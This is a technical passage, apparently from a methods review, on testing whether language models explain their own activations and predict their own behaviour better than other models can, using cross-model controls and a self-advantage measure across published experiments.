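The baseline should start from the same language model as the explainer and train on the same questions and answers, with text in place of activations. Everything else should match, as with the blind controls, including any limit on answer length. Training doesn't always help the baseline. When Millicent Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the text version of LatentQA, it averaged 0.54 on reconstructed texts, compared with 0.64 for Llama without the fine-tuning. The explainer should therefore be compared with the better of the trained and untrained baselines, chosen on separate questions. Also testing a much stronger model on the text, such as Opus in Bazzani and Mossing's experiment, helps show whether the text contains the answer at all.

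These baselines have to be rerun at every model size. A 7B baseline would make a 70B explainer look good simply because the larger model knows more, and a fixed 70B baseline could hide a real advantage that a 7B explainer has over text-only models of its own size. The experimenter should publish T alongside M and B, and test whether M − T grows with model size, using the same questions throughout.

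A test that removes questions a text-only reader can answer should use one strong reader to filter them for all model sizes. If each size has its own filter, the larger model ends up with a harder set. The baselines should then run again with fresh samples, because some questions will have stayed in the set only because the reader failed by bad luck.

A design like Torrielli and colleagues', where the text is identical and only the model's state differs, avoids much of this work because a text-only reader of any size has no basis for telling the cases apart. The analogy test in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* comes close to this design for single words. At the later tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, only the autoencoder for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested, still passed.

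## Asking one model to describe another model's features

An SAE feature's vector doesn't come from any single text, so a cross-model control is more useful than a text-only baseline. The experimenter trains a second model on the same vectors and labels as the self-explaining model, then has both describe the same features. If the self-explaining model did well only because it had learned what labels are usually like, a second model with the same training would do about as well, and a more capable one would probably do better. If the self-explaining model still outperforms a more capable second model, its advantage must come from something else.

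### The self-advantage

A lead on one target isn't enough. If Llama describes Llama's features better than Qwen does, Llama may simply be better at describing features, whichever model they come from. Comparing Llama's score on its own features with its score on Qwen's doesn't settle the matter either, because Qwen's features may be harder to describe or have worse labels. The experimenter needs every combination of explainer and target:

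| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | S_AA | S_AB |
| Explainer B | S_BA | S_BB |

The self-advantage compares the two self-explanations with the two cross-explanations:

(S_AA + S_BB − S_AB − S_BA) / 2.

To see what this measures, suppose that each score is a sum of three parts:

S_ET = e_E + t_T + c_ET,

where e_E is the general skill of explainer E, t_T is how easy target T is to describe, and c_ET is whatever is specific to that pairing. Each e and each t enters the formula once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. What remains is (c_AA + c_BB − c_AB − c_BA)/2, the average benefit of pairing a model with itself instead of with the other model. Skill at writing typical labels is part of e, so it cancels too, provided it helps equally on both targets.

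Real scores don't add up so neatly. For example, the same improvement in reading may add fewer points near the top of a scale. It is therefore best to publish all four scores along with the result.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a related measure for explanations of behaviour: a predictor's score with a model's own explanations minus its score with explanations from other model families. For a single target this is S_AA − S_BA, which removes the target's difficulty but not the difference in skill between the explainers. Averaged over both targets, it equals the self-advantage.

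### Five explainers for one target

In the main experiment on features, Li and colleagues fine-tuned five models to describe the SAE features of a target model, Llama-3.1-8B. They chose models that differ from the target in as few respects as possible. Llama-3-8B has the same architecture and nearly the same training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the target with further training to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger but has similar training, and Qwen3-8B is a model of similar size from another developer.

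The 70B model's activations have 8,192 entries, twice as many as the target's, so it needs a projection, which is a matrix that converts the target's vectors to the right length. Li and colleagues gave Qwen a projection as well. They started from random matrices, one for each layer, and trained them together with the explainer. For the 70B model they also tried a better starting point, a projection pre-trained to bring the two models' activations on the same web text as close together as possible.

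Li and colleagues trained all the explainers only on SAE features. They then tested the explainers on held-out features and on two kinds of vector not used in training: full activations from web text, and differences between the activations for two similar sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome.

| Explainer | Held-out features (judge) | Held-out features (simulator) | Full activations (simulator) | Activation differences (simulator) |
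|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Untrained target, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

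When other models explain the target's held-out features, Qwen gets 92 percent of the target's own judge score, and the 70B model with the pre-trained projection gets 97 percent. That 70B model also matches the target's simulator score. Most of the score on ordinary SAE features therefore doesn't depend on the explainer being the target. This doesn't show that the other models are guessing, because they also received the feature vectors.

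The outsiders do much worse on full activations. Qwen's score is 42 percent of the target's, and the 70B model's is 68 percent with the pre-trained projection and 25 percent with the random one. Both score below the untrained target, although the untrained target's score is the best from five scales. This is probably because an outsider learns its projection from SAE features alone, and what it learns doesn't carry over to other vectors. The target doesn't need a projection, since it receives every kind of vector in the form its own layers use.

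Li and colleagues conclude that a model explains itself better than other models can, even more capable ones. Their main evidence about capability is the 70B model, but its training put it at a disadvantage. They trained both the model and the projections with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small low-rank correction to each weight matrix, so a random projection could improve only in a limited number of directions. LoRA did no harm where no projection was needed, since the target scored 76.0 with it and 76.2 with full fine-tuning. Pre-training the projection raised the score from 63.9 to 74.1, a larger difference than any gap between the target and an outside model that doesn't use the random projection.

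Some of the remaining errors have little to do with the explainers. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the target's descriptions that the judge scored zero. They attributed about 28 percent of these failures to the explainer, 44 percent to poor labels, 11 percent to the judge, and the rest to features that activate too rarely to describe well. Poor labels lower every explainer's score on that target, which is another reason to compare scores within a target before comparing across targets.

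### A second target, with one score missing

Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target. The judge gave Gemma's descriptions of its own features a score of 43.5, and Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of them 34.5. But the instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57.1, nearly 14 points more than the target. A more skilful explainer can evidently make up for small differences between its activations and the target's.

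The self-advantage for Llama and Gemma also requires Gemma's score on Llama's features, which Li and colleagues don't report. For the self-advantage to be zero, that score would have to be

76.2 + 43.5 − 34.5 = 85.2,

which is nine points higher than Llama's score on its own features. This seems unlikely, so the self-advantage is probably positive. If Gemma did as well on Llama's features as Qwen did, the self-advantage would be about 7.5 points.

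### Learning from fewer labels

The gap between self-explanation and cross-explanation is wider when labels are scarce. Li and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on subsets of the data and report how much of its final score each reached with 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8 percent of the training set. Multiplying those shares by the final scores gives the approximate scores in brackets:

| Test | Llama on its own features | Qwen on Llama's features | Llama before training |
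|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out features, judge | 71% (54) | 35% (25) | 40 |
| Held-out features, simulator | 80% (36) | 24% (10) | 36 |
| Full activations, simulator | 89% (44) | 46% (10) | 43 |
| Activation differences, simulator | 81% (26) | 66% (8) | 21 |

The last column shows that much of Llama's lead existed before it was trained on any labels. On two of the four tests, Llama trained on 1,024 features per layer scored about the same as the untrained method. The judge's scores show that training mainly improved Llama's agreement with the labels.

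Qwen had a harder task with the same data because it had to learn the projections and the style of the labels together. A projection between two models with 4,096-entry activations has about 16.8 million numbers for each layer. A self-explainer needs fewer labels, which helps someone who wants descriptions of a new model's features because labels take a lot of work to produce. This saving is weaker as evidence of privileged access, because an experimenter could fit the projection using activations from unlabelled text, which are easy to collect, before training the outsider on any labels.

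### Predicting what an intervention will do

Li and colleagues report all four scores for two other tasks, with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B as both explainers and targets. The first task is to predict the result of activation patching, a way to find which parts of a model affect its answer. The experimenter runs the target on "Paris is the capital of", but replaces the activation at one token, across a block of layers, with the corresponding activation from "Rome is the capital of". The answer may change to Italy or remain France. The explainer receives the sentence, the location and the inserted vector, and predicts whether the answer will change and what it will be.

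The second task is input ablation. The target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer then predicts whether the target would answer differently without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. Before fine-tuning, only 5.0 percent of Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right in patching and 8.9 percent in ablation, so nearly all of the skill comes from fine-tuning.

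The last column of this table applies the self-advantage formula to the published scores:

| Task and measure | Qwen on Qwen | Llama on Llama | Llama on Qwen | Qwen on Llama | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, exact match | 64.0 | 48.6 | 54.1 | 41.7 | 8.4 |
| Patching, whether the answer changes (F1) | 80.2 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 4.4 |
| Patching, content of the answer | 71.0 | 54.6 | 65.4 | 47.6 | 6.3 |
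| Ablation, exact match | 83.4 | 63.8 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 16.2 |
| Ablation, whether the answer changes (F1) | 87.0 | 74.2 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 9.7 |
| Ablation, content of the answer | 90.6 | 75.3 | 71.6 | 67.8 | 13.3 |

The self-advantage is positive on every measure. If the errors in the four scores are independent, the standard error of the exact-match advantage is about 0.6 points in patching and 1.2 points in ablation, so the choice of test questions can't explain the advantage. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

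The ablation results also show why both models need to be tested as targets. Qwen beats Llama by 25.3 points on Qwen's answers, but Llama beats Qwen by only 7.1 points on Llama's answers. A researcher who tested only one target could have reported either number as the benefit of self-explanation. Under the additive model, that benefit is 16.2 points, and Qwen is also the better explainer by 9.1 points, which increases its lead on its own answers and reduces Llama's lead on Llama's.

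Neither task is mainly a test of reading activations. In patching, Li and colleagues also trained explainers without the inserted vector. Qwen's exact-match score on itself fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still above the 54.1 that Llama scored on Qwen with the vector. Llama's score on itself fell from 48.6 to 45.2, still above the 41.7 that Qwen scored on Llama with the vector. Using the self-explainers' scores without the vector in the formula gives a self-advantage of about 4.7 points, more than half of the original advantage, even though the outsiders still have the vector.

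In the ablation task, no explainer receives an activation from the target. The self-explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the model that answered the question, so it may work out what that model would answer without the hint. This is closer to predicting its own behaviour than to describing a feature. The two tasks show that being a copy of the target helps, but they don't measure how much it helps in describing features.

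### Compatible activation spaces

Separately trained models usually represent the same concept with different directions, so a vector from one is of little use to the other without a map between the two spaces. A copy of the target model doesn't need a map, because its later layers already process vectors in that form. The term c_AA, the benefit of pairing a model with itself, could therefore measure only this compatibility, and not any privileged access the model has to its own features.

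Llama-3-8B is the best evidence for this explanation. Its weights differ from those of the target, Llama-3.1-8B, yet its scores are within one point of the target's on all four measures. Llama-3.1-8B had further training on longer texts and more languages, but Li and colleagues still found a dot-product similarity of 97 percent between the two models' activations on the same text. The similarity to the target was 85 percent for the instruction-tuned model, 21 percent for the 70B model with the pre-trained projection, and 0.1 percent for Qwen. Explainers whose activations were more similar to the target's generally wrote better descriptions.

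Li and colleagues draw the same connection and use similarity to quantify privileged access. The disagreement is partly about what "privileged access" means. Their results support it in the sense that a model works more easily with vectors in its own format, but Llama-3-8B is a counterexample if the term means that an outsider cannot get the same information, because it is an outsider by any definition that depends on a model's weights.

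The similarity figures are also less informative than they appear. Li and colleagues calculated Qwen's figure directly from the two models' activations, without a projection. If the models used unrelated coordinate systems, the figure would be near zero even if both represented exactly the same information. Qwen scored 70.3 on held-out features despite a similarity of 0.1 percent, so a trained projection had clearly recovered a good deal of information.

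Even an advantage that no outsider could match would not show whether the model is introspecting on its activations or only using them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* compares introspection to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A copy of the target may do well with an inserted vector just by using it like any other activation.

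### Separating compatibility from privileged access

Three changes to the experiment would help to separate the two explanations.

One way to test whether compatibility explains the gap is to improve the map. If the outsider's score keeps rising with better maps until it equals the target's, compatibility was the cause. Pre-training the 70B model's projection raised its score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, but the target's was still 49.7. The remaining gap could be due to privileged access or to a map that is still poor, and the experiment does not show which.

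Sibling checkpoints, which are models that share most of their training, can also help separate privileged access from compatibility. Because a sibling has nearly the same activation space as the target, compatibility predicts no gap between their explanations, whereas privileged access predicts that the target will do better. Llama-3-8B showed no clear gap. Explainers trained on a base model can also work on its fine-tuned copies. Torrielli and colleagues, for example, recovered secret words from fine-tuned copies with an autoencoder trained only on the base model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining, and reconstruction quality fell noticeably only for the largest model. If that pattern is general, siblings of large models may be less compatible than siblings of small ones, which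 alone could produce a self-advantage that grows with size.

The remaining change is to give every explainer the same adapter training. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen had to learn a projection while the target received its own vectors directly. An experimenter could remove this difference by applying a fixed random rotation to the target's vectors, which would keep all the information but put it in an unfamiliar format, so the target would also have to learn a projection. If the target's score then fell to about Qwen's level, its lead had come from the familiar format. If it learned the projection from the same data and still did better than Qwen, the compatibility of the raw vectors could not fully explain its lead. The two models might still organise their concepts differently, in ways that no rotation or linear map can undo.

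### How far outsiders can catch up

Several methods from 2026 train maps between models, and they show how much of an outsider's disadvantage comes from translation. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, use a map of the form

A(x) = Wx + b,

which converts activations of a small model into activations of a larger one. They run both models on the same unlabelled text and train the map to minimise the squared error between the converted activation and the larger model's own. A feature is a direction that gets added to an activation, so its converted form is A(h + v) − A(h) = Wv, and the constant b drops out. With these maps, an explainer that had trained only on the features of Gemma-3-27B could also describe features of the 1B and 4B models, without any labels for them. The map learns to translate and the explainer learns to label, each from separate data. Li and colleagues'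 random projections had to learn both from the labels.

Such maps don't exist for every pair of models. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect several models through one shared space, using a small pair of linear adapters for each model. Before training, they tested how well a linear map from each candidate model's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B could pick out the matching text among 4,096. Every candidate succeeded either at least 90 percent or at most 5 percent of the time, and they kept only models from the higher group. With these models, they could use a text's activation in one model to find the same text among 3,600 in another more than 99 percent of the time. When many of the texts had similar meanings, the rate was 61 to 79 percent.

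Llama and Qwen models were both in the group that aligned well, which suggests that Qwen's low scores in Li and colleagues' experiment were partly due to its projection. An outsider from the group that failed the check would probably describe the target badly, and the result would look like strong evidence of privileged access. Ministral's accuracy of 0.08 when reading Llama's activations may be an example. Alongside every outsider's score, an experimenter should report how well the two spaces align on text not used to fit the map.

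*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) comes closest to training adapters equally for every explainer. Each explainer, including the target itself, gets a new adapter that turns an activation into a series of vectors in the explainer's embedding space. The adapter first learns to help the explainer reconstruct the source text, then the adapter and explainer both train on questions about the text. The study scores 1,500 answers by their word overlap with a reference answer (ROUGE-L) and their similarity to it in meaning (BERTScore).

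With equal training, the target's lead nearly disappears. On the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama beat the smaller Qwen3-4B by 0.012 on ROUGE-L, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.022, and by 0.010 on BERTScore, with an interval that reaches zero. On the activations of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma led Qwen by 0.004 on one measure and trailed it by 0.004 on the other, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. A larger outsider did better still:

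| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B's activations | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target | 0.286 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |

Llama's lead over Qwen3-4B came almost entirely from questions about specific facts, where Llama's ROUGE-L was 0.295 and Qwen's was 0.265. Qwen was slightly ahead on summaries. This fits the idea that a map between models preserves the general topic but loses some detail. Classification questions are a weaker test of reading activations, because the trained explainer could answer many of them reasonably well with the activation removed.

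However, the size of the lead depends on how the answers are scored. Zhao and colleagues retrained the same method on their own data and had a language model judge the answers. Llama scored 0.492 on its own activations and Qwen3-4B scored 0.439, a much clearer lead. Overlap with a reference answer may be too crude a measure to capture the details in which the two models' answers differ.

Their own method reversed the order. It first trains an explainer to reconstruct the source text from the activation, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction. Zhao and colleagues then sample eight reconstructions for each activation, score them, and train the explainer to prefer the better ones, over several rounds. These are the overall scores before and after that preference training, using the round that did best on validation data:

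| Target | Explainer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Itself | 0.458 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Itself | 0.473 | 0.587 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.638 |

A cross-model control run before preference training would have shown self-explanation ahead by six or seven points for both target models. After preference training, a 4-billion-parameter model described a 24-billion-parameter model's activations better than the larger model did. Further training of the same explainers removed the earlier lead, so that lead was not a fixed property of the pairing between explainer and target.

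There are reasons for some caution about the outsider's new lead. Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the outsider's model family, scored the reconstructions both during training and in the final evaluation, which could favour Qwen's wording. Preference training also made many outputs repetitive. The share of Qwen's reconstructions for Llama with heavy repetition rose from 1.5 to 37 percent. Both methods also test whether an explainer can recover a short text from its final activation, which it can do without learning anything about how the target processes the text. The results show that outsiders can catch up on this task, but SAE features and differences between activations might be harder to translate.

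### A grid that could test the effect of size

None of these experiments shows whether the self-advantage grows with model size. That would require models of several sizes as explainers and as targets, from at least two families. The self-advantage can then compare models of the same size from different families, and do so again at each size. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Size | A on A | B on B | A on B | B on A | Self-advantage |
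|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 50 | 46 | 42 | 44 | 5 |
| 70B | 70 | 68 | 63 | 65 | 5 |

If both families explained their own features at least 20 points better at 70B, but explainers from outside each family improved by about as much, the self-advantage would stay at 5 points. Larger models would then be better explainers, but with no greater advantage on their own features. If the self-advantage rose from 5 to 15 points, something about the pairing of explainer and explained model would matter more at the larger size, and we would need the compatibility tests to identify it.

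Having models of different sizes describe each other's features shows where the improvement in self-explanation comes from. Suppose that in family A, the 7B model scores 50 on its own features, while the 70B model scores 70 on its own and 65 on the 7B model's. Of the 20-point difference in self-explanation, 15 points then come from using a better explainer and 5 from moving to a target that is easier to describe. If having the 7B model describe the 70B model's features gives a very different split, the effects of explainer and target don't simply add up. The two models have different features, but this doesn't distort comparisons between explainers of the same target, because they all describe the same features.

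Published results fill in only parts of such a grid. Meng and colleagues trained explainers for three sizes of Gemma 3 on their own features, with 12,000 labels each. In a layer about a quarter of the way through each model, 14.6 percent of descriptions agreed with the label at 1B, 35.2 percent at 4B and 49.2 percent at 27B, on their strictest random sample. The explainer and the target both change from one score to the next. They also had the 27B model describe the smaller models' features, but results for small explainers of large targets and for a second model family are missing.

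*Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests several explainers on Llama's activations, and one explainer on several target models. With Qwen3-4B as the explainer, ROUGE-L was 0.266 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.269 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.274 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.299 for Yi-1.5-34B, so the largest target was also the easiest to read. Qwen3-4B scored lower on its own activations, at 0.254. It may be worse at explaining itself, or its activations may just be harder to read. Distinguishing between these would require Llama's score on Qwen's activations, which is missing.

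Each combination of explainer and target in the full grid needs its own blind score, because an outsider may guess differently from the target even after the same training. All combinations should also use the same number of labels, the same kind of adapter and the same amount of unlabelled text for fitting the map. Two families at four sizes would give eight models and 64 combinations. The experimenter can save compute by recording each target's activations once and reusing them for every explainer. With recorded activations, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trained a 4B explainer for a 12B target in about 14 GPU-hours per pass through the data, compared with about 34 when the 12B model explained itself.

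## Asking one model to predict another model's behaviour

The cross-model control also works for behaviour. The experimenter trains models A and B on the same examples of A's behaviour, then asks both to predict what A will do in new situations. If A makes better predictions than B, A may be using information about itself that the examples don't contain.

Behaviour is easier to compare than features. Both models read the questions as ordinary text, so B doesn't need a projection to translate A's activations. The experimenter can also check the predictions reliably by running A and seeing what it does. However, a model could predict its own behaviour well without being able to describe any of its features.

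Training on the same examples gives B the same chance as A to learn A's habits, such as a preference for even numbers. Running the test in both directions and calculating the self-advantage, as with features, also removes the effect of differences in general skill at prediction. But A can still do better by using its own choices as guesses. Suppose the question is which country A would name next after France, Japan and Portugal. If the examples don't determine the answer, each model may guess the country it would name itself, which for A is the right answer.

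A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the training examples teach both models the answer to a share q of the questions. For the rest, each model works out what it would say itself and succeeds with probability s. B's own answer agrees with A's with probability a. Ignoring lucky guesses,

A's accuracy = q + (1 − q)s

B's accuracy = q + (1 − q)sa,

so A leads by (1 − q)s(1 − a). If q is 0.2, s is 0.4 and a is 0.5, A scores 52 percent and B 36 percent, although A has done nothing except answer the question as itself. The lead also grows with s. If a larger pair of models had an s of 0.8, A would lead by 32 points instead of 16, only because both models had become better at working out their own answers.

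### Predicting the second letter

The test comes from *Looking Inward*, in which Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B. They typically quoted the opening of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of what the model would write next. If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". They also asked whether the model would continue a series with an even number, or choose the option that brought in more money. They asked about a property of the answer because a model could otherwise ignore the hypothetical and answer the original question. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning.

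Each model trained on 30,000 examples from six datasets. The test used the same kinds of property but six other datasets. Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. These are the results for the two models with published scores in both directions:

| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama-3.1-70B | Accuracy on GPT-4o |
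|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The self-advantage is 14.8 points. GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, but Llama was the better predictor on this task by about 2 points, so general capability can't explain Llama's lead in predicting its own behaviour. A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain it either, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 percent after 10,000 examples.

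GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour only 0.8 points better than its outside predictors did. Binder and colleagues suspect that it was too weak to work out an answer and then a property of that answer in one step. In the simple model above, this would be a low s. A self-advantage that appears only in stronger models may therefore come from their being better at this kind of reasoning.

Two further experiments tested whether the models were relying on more than their training examples. The examples contained only the most likely answer to each question, but Llama also learned to predict how often it would give other answers. When it predicted the second letter of the next animal in a list, the average error in its probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training GPT-4o on the same examples reduced the error only to 21.3 points. The effect was weaker for other properties of Llama's answers.

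In the second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its answers to other questions too, but the new training included no self-predictions. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent.

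We would expect both results if the model predicts itself by working out what it would say. Binder and colleagues propose this mechanism, which they call self-simulation. They count it as introspection because their definition requires only that the model has information about itself that a stronger model couldn't get from the same training data. Self-simulation would not count under a definition that requires the model to monitor its own processing.

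### Where the advantage disappeared

Self-simulation should fail when the answer is too long to work out in one step, and it did. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of their reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. Even predicting the third word of a reply was too difficult for them.

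The advantage also disappeared when Binder and colleagues asked whether a model would give in to a hint or to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 percent accuracy, well above the 50 percent baseline, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent. Evidently a model can learn a lot about when it gives in to pressure, but another model can learn just as much from the same examples.

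Training on self-prediction did not lead to wider self-knowledge either. On tests of what models know about themselves and their situation, the trained models improved consistently only at predicting tokens, which closely resembles the training task. They did not clearly improve at coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Allowing for similarity

Model A may predict its own behaviour better than other models do because its guesses resemble its behaviour. If so, a model very similar to A should have most of the same advantage. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including pairs that differed only in the random seed used for training and pairs that had little in common.

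They compared two measurements of what a model knows about grammar. For a pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, only one of which is grammatical, the direct measurement is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. For the other measurement, they asked the model in words which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and recorded the probabilities of its possible replies. They gave the models no extra training. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its replies should track its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model.

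On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models differed enough to be informative, a model's replies correlated with its own probabilities at no more than 0.25. They correlated about equally well with the probabilities of a copy trained from another seed. The correlation was significantly lower, by 0.03, only with the probabilities of unrelated models. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in news, Wikipedia articles, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, gave the same result. So did an analysis restricted to the largest models.

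Song and colleagues also adjusted for how similar each pair's probabilities were. After this adjustment, a model's correlation with itself was slightly lower than its correlation with other models. The adjustment is open to question because it extends a straight trend line beyond all the other pairs to get the expected score for a self-comparison, where the probabilities correlate perfectly. The comparison with copies from other seeds doesn't rely on that line, but it exists only for OLMo models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

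Models below 70 billion parameters judged grammar better through their probabilities, while those at or above 70 billion did better when asked in words. The replies of large models also agreed more closely with the probabilities of other large models. A researcher who compared each model's replies only with its own probabilities might have mistaken this general agreement among large models for better self-knowledge.

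This doesn't contradict the results of *Looking Inward*, where untrained models did no better than the baseline either. But it leaves open how much of the trained models' lead another model would have matched if it had closely resembled the target. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey suggests that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show they are aware of how they process anything. This reading fits both sets of results.

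An experimenter can check for self-simulation by separating the test questions that A and B would answer alike from those they would answer differently. If A predicts its own behaviour better than B does only because A works out its own answer, A's lead should disappear on the questions where the two models agree. On the questions where they disagree, many of B's wrong predictions should match B's own answers.

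### Swapping the explanation

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues had a model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. They then asked a second model, rather than the first, to predict how the first would answer a similar question with up to two details changed, such as the patient's age. They report the benefit of the explanation as a ceiling-adjusted gain, which is the rise in the second model's accuracy as a share of the largest possible rise.

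To test for privileged access, they replaced each explanation with one from another model family that had given the same answer. The predictors came from outside the families of both the model and the substitute. The first three columns of numbers cover up to three of the strongest models in each family, and the last covers every size tested:

| Family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another family's | Uplift | Uplift, all sizes |
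|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Every uplift is statistically distinguishable from zero but small. An explanation from another model family provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Without any explanation, the predictors were right a little over 70 percent of the time, so the uplifts amount to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 points of accuracy.

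Mayne and colleagues don't report the uplift for each model size, but it can be partly inferred from the last column. Adding smaller models to the pool of substitutes changed the uplift by only 0.1 points for the three proprietary families, so the larger changes for Qwen and Gemma must come mostly from their own smaller models. The averages imply an uplift of about 5 points for the three smallest Qwen models and about −2 for the smallest Gemma, so size seems to have opposite effects in the two families. Mayne and colleagues also found that models with more helpful explanations tended to have a larger uplift. That would suggest a larger uplift for the larger Qwen models, contrary to the estimate for that family. The published averages aren't enough to tell whether the uplift grows with size.

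The uplift doesn't seem to come mainly from models consulting the reasoning they wrote before answering. It was still 3.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.9 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, and it didn't rise steadily with more reasoning.

Similarity remains a possible explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers gave the employee a longer tenure and more education, the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right about GPT-5.2's answer when given its own explanation and wrong when given Sonnet's. GPT-5.2's explanation could be accurate because the model observed its own reasoning, or because it listed the factors it generally gives weight to. Another model that weighs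 the same factors could have written the same explanation. Every substitute explanation came from a different model family, so the experiment can't show whether one from the same family would have worked as well.

### Training two models on each other's data

Karvonen and colleagues found no self-advantage when they ran the test from *Looking Inward* on the behaviour they had collected for *Would this change your answer?* They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer yes-or-no questions about whether an edit to a prompt would change a behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15.

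For each target, Qwen and Llama trained on the same 23,944 examples with the same settings. The test had 1,497 new questions about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. All four trained predictors came close to Claude Opus 4.8 or matched it, although Opus had no training on the target's behaviour and worked from the transcript alone.

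This is surprising because Li and colleagues had found a clear self-advantage with the same two model families when they asked what the models would answer without a hint. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that such advantages may be fragile, noting that *Looking Inward* had found none with hints either. They also suggest that their questions may cover such varied behaviour that both models were still learning the target's general habits, and that any use of privileged access would come later in training.

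### How both results can be right

The February experiment could detect a much smaller effect than the August one. The accuracy of a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time on about 1,400 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the difference between two such predictors could have a standard error of up to 1.6 points. With that many questions, an advantage of about 1 point, the size of Mayne and colleagues' uplifts, would be hard to detect. Mayne and colleagues had 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged over several models and predictors.

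Li and colleagues found a much larger self-advantage, and noise can't explain the difference. But their self-advantage was smaller for predicting whether an edit would change the answer, which is closer to what Karvonen and colleagues asked, than for predicting the exact new answer. A model can predict its new answer by working out what it would say, whereas judging whether an edit matters requires comparing two situations, which an outsider can often do by judging whether the edited detail looks important. The August prompts also usually produced long replies, which the models in *Looking Inward* couldn't simulate.

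The studies also differed in what information the outsider had. In the August experiment, both predictors had the target's full reply before they answered, which gave the outsider much of the information it needed. In *Looking Inward*, neither model had the target's reply to the question. In the February experiment, the target could state its own criteria in its explanation, while the substitute's author had only the information that both had given the same answer.

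Fine-tuning could have put the August self-predictors at a disadvantage, because it changes the model while the answer key still records the original model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues avoided this by training the outsider on the behaviour of the fine-tuned target. Karvonen and colleagues tried a training penalty that kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but Qwen's predictions did not improve.

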